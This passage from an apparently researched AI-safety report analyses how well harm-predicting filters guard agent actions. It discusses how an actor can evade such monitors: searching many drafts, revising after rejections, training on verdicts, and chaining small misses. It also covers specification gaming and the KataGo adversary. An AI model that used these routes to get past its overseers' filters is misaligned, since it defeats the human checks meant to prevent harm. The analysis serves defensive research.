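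Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the score differed from the real goal. For example, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, but the goal was to keep moving forward without falling. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they did better on the real goal than agents trained to maximise the score. A quantilizer that used the top 1% also did substantially better than imitation of all the demonstrations for the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

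### Coverage control

Wachi and colleagues prove a limit that covers many selection rules at once. Let w be how many times as likely a rule is to choose a given passing action as a random choice would be. The average of w over passing actions is always 1. The *coverage coefficient*, V, is the average of w², which is 1 for a random choice and grows as the rule concentrates on fewer actions. If R is residual risk and C is contamination, then

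|R − C| ≤ √((V − 1) × C × (1 − C)).

N doesn't appear in this inequality, so the limit stays the same for any number of candidates as long as V doesn't grow. With a contamination of 1% and a coverage coefficient of 2, the right-hand side is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 percentage points, so residual risk is at most about 11%.

A rule reaches that limit if it picks each harmful action 11 times as often as a random choice would and each harmless one 0.9 times as often. Drawing at random from the top half also has a coverage coefficient of 2, but its risk can't exceed 2%, because it never makes an action more than twice as likely as a random choice would. When contamination is low, limiting the largest w therefore protects against harm better than limiting the average of w².

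The rule that Wachi and colleagues tested, *constrained pessimistic sampling*, limits both. It first clips task scores to a fixed range of width S. It then gives each passing action the weight

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β),

and picks actions in proportion to their weights. The developer chooses β, and the system sets λ so that the weights average 1. Suppose four drafts have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β at 1, λ is about 1.67 and the agent picks the drafts with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β at 4, the probabilities are 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%, which is closer to a random choice.

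The coverage coefficient is at most 1 + S/β. The proof also shows that no weight exceeds 1 + S/β, so residual risk is at most C × (1 + S/β). If S equals β and contamination is 1%, this bound is 2%, compared with 11% from the general inequality.

In the toy problem, contamination was 2.5% and S was 4. With β at 1, the limit from the largest weight is 12.5%, and the measured rate of harmful choices stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for up to 8,192 drafts. With 8,192 drafts, taking the highest score led to harm 99.96% of the time. Lowering β makes the rule less cautious, and the rate rose to 4.2% at β = 0.1 and 15% at β = 0.02. With β at 1, the average true reward was about 0.79 out of a possible 0.8, but this doesn't show that the rule sacrifices little usefulness, because all the harmless drafts that passed the filter in this problem were equally useful.

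In the language-model test, the result depended on the reward model. With Beaver, whose highest scores favoured harmful responses, the cautious rule stayed closer to the harm rate of a random choice than plain best-of-N did. With Skywork, which favoured harmless responses, the cautious rule returned a harmful response 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N, because it made less use of the safety information in Skywork's scores. Coverage control therefore protects against a task score that favours harm, but is somewhat less safe than plain best-of-N when the score favours harmless actions.

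Caution can also make the agent less useful. Wachi and colleagues bound this loss by two terms. One grows with β, because a more cautious agent passes up good actions, and the other shrinks with β, because a more cautious agent is less exposed to errors in the task score. The best β depends on the size of those errors, which developers may not know. But once they set β, they can use as many candidates as their computing budget allows. Huang and colleagues tested a similar rule, without a safety filter, on school mathematics problems. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of plain best-of-N rose and then fell, while the cautious rule's accuracy didn't decline.

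### Softer selection in robots

*Soft best-of-N* picks candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(b × score), where b sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. The choice is random when b is zero and approaches plain best-of-N when b is very large. The guarantee is weaker than for the linear weights above because these weights rise exponentially with the score. For example, if clipped scores cover a range of 1 and b is 16, one action can be up to nine million times as likely as another.

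Khattar and colleagues tested this rule on the simulated robot arms described earlier, with 75 candidates and faulty predictions. They tried four strengths, and the table shows the one they highlight for each fault.

| Fault in the predictions | Tasks completed safely, plain → soft | Attempts with a violation, plain → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
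| Noisy object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Soft selection improved both safety and task completion here. However, each change is less than two standard errors if the 600 attempts per setting are independent, and picking the best of four strengths probably exaggerates the benefit. The highlighted strengths also differed between faults (16, 8 and 2), and no single strength was best on both measures for every fault, so a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the predictor wouldn't know which to use. The softest setting lost most of the benefit for the two arm faults because it discarded useful information in the scores.

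The researchers also refitted the weights that the robot gave to predicted safety and task progress. They did this separately for each fault, using saved decisions rescored in an accurate simulator, and combined the new weights with soft selection. This worked well for the hardest tasks near people when the simulated arm was too strong. At N = 75, the robot completed 43 of 50 attempts safely with two violations, compared with 34 safe completions and six violations for soft selection with the original weights.

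The gains didn't carry over to the other tests. On 57 tasks not used for fitting, the new weights for the arm that was too strong raised safe completions only from 52.3% to 53.9% and cut violations from 5.4% to 4.4%. For the arm that was too weak, they lowered safe completions from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. The fit for each arm fault used only 90 decisions from three tasks, which may be too few. With noisy object positions, safe completions rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same tasks. The fitted weight on safety was zero, so the robot ignored predicted violations. The fitting maximised a combined score for safety and progress, and with such noisy forecasts, weighting only task progress gave the highest score.

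### Several evaluators

Developers can try to reduce the rating errors that lead an agent to select a harmful draft. The agent could average the ratings of several evaluators, so that one evaluator's mistake counts for less. It could instead use the most pessimistic rating, so that a draft fails if any evaluator detects a problem.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps. Suppose J evaluators have errors of the same size, with an average correlation of ρ between them. Averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

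J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators would. In one of their tests, four evaluators were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only 1.8.

If the evaluators' average error is normally distributed with variance v, the selected response's score overstates its quality on average by at most √(2v ln N), where N is the number of candidates, plus any offset that affects all responses to a request equally. The selected response is on average worse than the best candidate by at most twice that square root. If each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 100 candidates, the limit on overstatement is 3.0 with one evaluator, 1.5 with four independent ones, and 2.5 with four whose errors are correlated enough to make them equivalent to 1.5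 independent ones. The limit still grows with N because selection continues to favor responses that the evaluators' shared errors overrate.

Agreement among evaluators doesn't rule out a shared error. If three predictors all rate a draft's risk at 0.1%, the true risk could still be 10%. Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores alone can't reveal such an error, so developers need some outside measure of the truth. Noise in that measure looks like an error that all the evaluators share. Two measures with unrelated errors can correct for this, but on real mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers gave a guarantee too loose to be useful, and a precise estimate would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

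In the main comparison, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics test problems. The answer chosen by the best single evaluator was right 7.5% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest average rating from five evaluators raised this to 10.0%, and using their most pessimistic rating instead raised it to 10.8%, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. A perfect choice among the same answers would have been right about 37% of the time. Compared with a typical single evaluator, averaging all five raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and clearly reduced how much the chosen answer's score was overstated.

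Shared errors also limit the benefit of requiring every predictor to approve a draft. Suppose each predictor misses 10% of harmful drafts. If the misses were independent, two predictors would both miss 1% and three would all miss 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each predictor's misses are drafts that every predictor misses, and the rest are independent. Two predictors then both miss 5.3% of harmful drafts and three all miss 5.0%, and adding more never brings the miss rate below 5%. Each added predictor also increases the share of harmless drafts rejected. If each independently rejects 5% of them, three together reject 14%.

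### A second check on the chosen action

A second check can examine only the action the agent has chosen. It runs once per decision rather than once per candidate, so it can be slower and more thorough, such as a human review or a trial run on a copy of the system. If the agent takes a harmless default action whenever the check rejects its choice, the remaining risk equals the original risk multiplied by the share of harmful *chosen* actions that the check misses.

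That share can be much larger than the check's overall miss rate. In the example above, the second predictor misses 10% of all harmful drafts but 53% of those the first predictor missed. If the chosen action is harmful in 15% of decisions, an independent check with a 10% miss rate would reduce the risk to 1.5%, but this one would reduce it only to 7.9%. The risk could be higher still if the kind of draft that both predictors miss tends to get a high task score.

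The risk also depends on what the agent does after a rejection. If it moves to the draft with the next-highest task score until one passes the second, independent check, the result is the same as applying both checks to every candidate and taking the highest-scoring one that passes. The agent again gets up to N chances to find a harmful draft that both checks miss. Stopping after the first rejection avoids this, but the agent then more often defaults to doing nothing. If the second check also rejects 5% of harmless choices, the agent falls back on its default in about 18% of decisions.

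The second check helps most when it uses information that the harm predictor lacked. For example, a trial run showed that the program described earlier overwrote a project's source code. A second language model that reads only the command would probably miss the damage, especially if its training data resembles the harm predictor's.

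## Does it matter whether the actor samples blindly or learns from rejections?

It matters whether the actor learns from rejections. An actor that draws its drafts independently finds the predictor's mistakes only by chance, and the earlier formulas in N describe how often that happens. An actor that revises its drafts after rejections, or trains on the predictor's verdicts, can find the same mistakes in far fewer attempts, so its risk doesn't depend on N alone. Limiting an actor's foresight therefore gives little protection unless developers also limit how much it searches and what it learns from the filter.

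### Independent drafts, revised drafts and trained actors

The simple formulas assume independent sampling, so each draft has the same probability e of being harmful and passing the filter, regardless of what happened to earlier drafts.

When an actor revises a rejected draft, e can change from one draft to the next. The earlier predictor misses 2% of harmful drafts and rejects 10% of harmless ones. If 5% of first drafts are harmful, about 34% of the drafts it rejects are harmful. If the actor discards a rejected draft and draws a fresh one, the chance of harm returns to 5%. If it edits the rejected draft instead, the edit may remove the danger, or it may remove only whatever raised the rating.

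| Next draft after a rejection | Share that is harmful | Miss rate | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draft | 5% | 2% | 0.12% |
| Edit that removes the danger 95% of the time | 1.7% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Edit that removes the danger half the time | 17% | 2% | 0.45% |
| The same edit, if it also makes the danger harder to detect | 17% | 20% | 4.4% |

Revising a rejected draft can be safer than writing a fresh one or much more dangerous, even with the same number of attempts. A developer who measures e on first drafts therefore doesn't know the risk of an agent that acts on revised ones.

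Training an actor on the filter's verdicts can make it more likely to produce harmful drafts that the predictor misses, even if the actor has no information about the filter. Suppose developers repeatedly train an actor to imitate its own drafts that passed. Each round multiplies the share of every kind of draft by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. At the start, 95% of drafts are harmless and pass 90% of the time. One draft in 2,000 is of a harmful kind that the predictor always misses. The other harmful drafts pass 1% of the time, so the overall miss rate is again 2%. The kind that the predictor always misses grows from 0.05% of drafts to 0.15% after ten rounds, 9% after 50 and 95% after 100. Picking one of N independent drafts can make a given kind at most N times as likely, but these 100 rounds make it 1,900 times as likely.

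The outcome depends on which harmless drafts the predictor rejects. If it always passes the same 90% and rejects the rest, the dangerous kind never exceeds about 0.06%, because it has no advantage over harmless drafts that also always pass. But developers seldom train an actor only to pass a filter. If they also reward high task scores, and the dangerous kind scores a little higher, its share grows again.

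*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a similar ranking of the ways to use a "helper" model, based on the risk that the main system exploits the helper's errors. The risk is high when the helper supplies the training signal, because exploiting its errors then raises the score that training maximises. The risk is lower when developers only consult the helper. Their choices can still favour systems that exploit its errors if they abandon training runs or change settings because of its verdicts, much as researchers overfit to a test set they use repeatedly. A single final check is harder to exploit because the main system can't use trial and error. The essay calls its ratings subjective. The closest experiments are the studies of safe reinforcement learning described earlier, in which agents learned from cost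 estimates that were too low.

### How repeated questions wear out a test

Statisticians have studied a close parallel, in which an analyst repeatedly questions the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares questions fixed in advance with questions that depend on earlier answers. If the analyst fixes m questions in advance, the amount of data needed to answer them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of m. If the questions can depend on earlier answers, and the analyst computes each answer directly from the data, the amount needed can grow in proportion to m, even with a single round of adaptation.

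One of their examples shows why. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 records, each with 10,000 measurements that are pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst wants a weighted combination of measurements with a high average, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The true average of every combination is zero. If the analyst writes down 10,000 random combinations in advance and keeps the best, it averages about 0.04 in the data. If the analyst checks whether each measurement averages above or below zero and combines them all with matching signs, the result averages 0.80. The analyst queries the data about 10,000 times either way, but the second result is larger because each answer reveals the direction of one small error, and the final combination adds all the errors together.

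Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a similar mistake with a held-out test set. The simulated analyst tried to predict random labels from 10,000 random variables. The analyst used the test set to help choose 500 variables, then used it again to measure the classifier's accuracy. The result was over 63%, although the true accuracy of any classifier could not exceed 50%. The test set would have given a fair estimate for a classifier chosen without it.

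The 2015 paper also gives an upper limit on how much the answers can raise the chance of a wrong result. Suppose a test gives a wrong result with probability β for any question fixed in advance. After k yes-or-no answers there are 2^k possible records of answers, and each could lead the analyst to a different next question. The chance of a wrong result on that question is therefore at most 2^k × β. If β is one in a million, this limit is about 0.1% after ten answers, but after 20 it is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The limit covers the worst case, and most sequences of questions raise the chance much less.

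In a harm filter, β would be the chance that the predictor misses a harmful draft written without any knowledge of the predictor's errors. Those errors don't change after training, just as a test set's quirks don't change after it is collected, and each verdict reveals something about them. How much an actor can learn depends on what the filter returns. Suppose it returns only "rejected" or "passed", the agent takes the first draft that passes, and the actor remembers nothing from earlier decisions. Then the actor writes a new draft only when all the previous ones have been rejected, so it could have written the whole list of N drafts beforehand. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore at most N × β, as long as β also holds for drafts written after a rejection. This limit becomes much weaker if the filter gives scores or reasons, or if the actor remembers verdicts from earlier decisions,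 because the actor could then see many different records of feedback.

Limiting the number of rejections helps. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a session of m checks ends after B failures, the chance of a wrong result grows by a factor of at most m^B. For example, the first 99 verdicts of a session could form about 6 × 10²⁹ different sequences without a limit, but only about 160,000 if at most three are rejections. Claude Code's limit of 20 rejections in a session helps in the same way, but 20 is far too many for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

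Another remedy is to reveal less with each answer. The 2015 paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, only confirms a result when the training data and the held-out data agree, and otherwise returns an answer with added noise. In the simulation, this prevented overfitting to the test set. A harm filter can't copy the method exactly, because noise in the decision would let some harmful drafts through. Developers could keep the decision exact and either withhold the scores and reasons or make them less precise.

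### Why large harms may need too many mistakes

In their 2026 paper on the disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues give grounds for optimism about harms that are unlikely to result from a single wrong prediction and that need many misses, or very large ones, that fit together. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. If harming each user takes 100 turns of gradual influence, and the predictor has to wrongly judge every turn safe, the harm requires 10,000 misses. If 1% of predictors with a similar overall error make any given miss, and the misses are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The paper offers this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

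Even a very rare kind of predictor could be a likely result if training pushed towards it. Bengio and colleagues compare a dangerous predictor to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if it gets some signal that it is getting closer. Training in their design provides no such signal, because it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that it responds to, such as unusually steep gradients. The paper suggests testing for this by checking whether such features distinguish dangerous predictors from others with a similar loss. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about getting models to reveal what they know, Bengio likewise argues that predictors that act as agents make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors.

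The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor but not unintentional, uncoordinated mistakes. It also leaves out the safety of agents built on the predictor, deliberate misuse, queries designed to mislead the predictor, and systems in which several predictors interact. The paper measures risk by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it doesn't establish whether that data reveals every relevant hazard. Even for an ideal predictor, the paper has to assume that many releases, each acceptable alone, don't add up to an unacceptable risk. The analysis also doesn't cover predictors trained on feedback from their own deployment.

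### What a search can do with scattered mistakes

The case for worrying about selection starts with the predictor's accidental mistakes, which the theorem leaves out. Even if these mistakes are unrelated, the actor's search can find a plan that combines them. Suppose a plan causes harm only if the predictor misses the danger in all three of its steps. If the misses are independent and each has a 1% probability, a given plan has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. But among a million independent plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

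| Misses that the harm needs | Chance for one plan | At least one of 100 plans | At least one of 10,000 | At least one of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

At a 1% miss rate, each additional miss required multiplies the search needed by 100. If a harm needs 10,000 independent misses, blind search is hopeless, since even a trillion plans would only raise the chance of success from 10^−20,000 to 10^−19,988. If it needs two or three, a large search can find them. The argument about coordination doesn't apply to harms that need only one miss. A database restore that wipes out a week of payments takes one command, and if the actor drafts 100 such commands independently, there is a 63% chance that the predictor misses at least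 one.

The table assumes blind sampling. If the actor gets a verdict on each step and can keep the steps that passed, it needs about 100 attempts per step, or 300 in total, instead of a million complete plans. With 1,000 attempts, it succeeds 99.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 complete plans drawn blindly. Bengio and colleagues keep signals like these step verdicts out of the predictor's training, but an actor that revises its plans can get them from the filter. A filter that judges only complete plans gives the actor less information.

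Errors shared by the steps of one plan raise the chance that the plan gets through, while errors shared across plans reduce how much the actor gains by trying more of them. Suppose that half of the misses on each step come from a blind spot that covers the whole plan, such as a wrong belief about how the service stores its backups. A plan then gets through about 0.5% of the time, 5,000 times as often as with independent misses. If each plan has a separate blind spot, at least one of 100 plans gets through 39% of the time. If all the plans share the same blind spot, that chance stays near 0.5%. If the three steps fail independently but every plan repeats the same three errors, the chance stays at one in a million even after a million plans.

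The optimistic argument therefore seems convincing for harms that need thousands of separate misses, but only if the misses don't share a cause. In the chatbot example, one mistaken belief about how distress appears in writing could produce most of the 10,000 misses. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors coincide with ways a predictor can vary without much worsening its training score. An honest predictor with no hidden goal could hold the mistaken belief about distress, so their theorem would not cover the resulting harm.

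In 2024, Bengio and colleagues left open whether the proposing agent might learn loopholes in the risk estimator. The question arose because they planned to estimate risk with neural networks, which are vulnerable to inputs chosen to mislead them. The 2026 paper doesn't answer it, since it leaves agents built on the predictor to future work. The pessimistic bound would cover an actor that learns from rejections, but only if the system could compute the bound exactly.

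### What limiting the actor achieves

A short planning horizon makes it harder for an actor to plan its way past the filter, but it doesn't limit how many candidate actions the actor can generate. Training can also still shape the actor around the filter's errors, and a simple training algorithm can do this even if the actor has no foresight.

The actor also doesn't have to be as capable as the predictor to learn to exploit it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an experiment with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent against it using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. Go may not be typical of other tasks, as the essay notes, but the result suggests that making the guardrail at least as capable as the actor, as Bengio and colleagues recommended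 in 2025, isn't enough if the actor trains against it.

Restricting the set of possible actions gives stronger protection. Dwork and colleagues point out that if a data set is large enough to answer every question in a limited class accurately, it doesn't matter whether the analyst bases each question on earlier answers. The same reasoning applies to a filter. If an actor can take only 200 actions in a given situation, developers can check the predictor's rating of each one, and feedback can't lead the actor to an action they haven't checked. A driving system that chooses among a few hundred combinations of steering and braking might come close to this, but an actor that writes code can't, because the number of possible programs is practically unlimited.

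For such an actor, developers have to limit search and feedback directly. They can cap the number of drafts, report only whether the complete plan passed, end the task after a few rejections, and clear the actor's memory of verdicts before the next task. They can also keep the verdicts out of its training. These limits make the agent less useful, because an actor that doesn't know why the filter rejected a draft is less likely to fix the real problem. Codex often finds an acceptable alternative after a rejection, but it would probably do so less often if the filter gave no reasons. Developers could send the reasons to a human reviewer instead, but this would slow the work.

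Developers can also undo these limits by accident. If they try several versions of an actor and keep the one that the filter rejects least often, they are selecting on the filter's verdicts, even if the actor never receives them. Some of the versions with few rejections will be safer, and others will produce more of the harmful drafts that the predictor misses. To tell them apart, developers need a measure of harm that they didn't use to choose the version. That measure also becomes less reliable each time they use it to choose a version, so the safest remedy is to collect fresh test cases.
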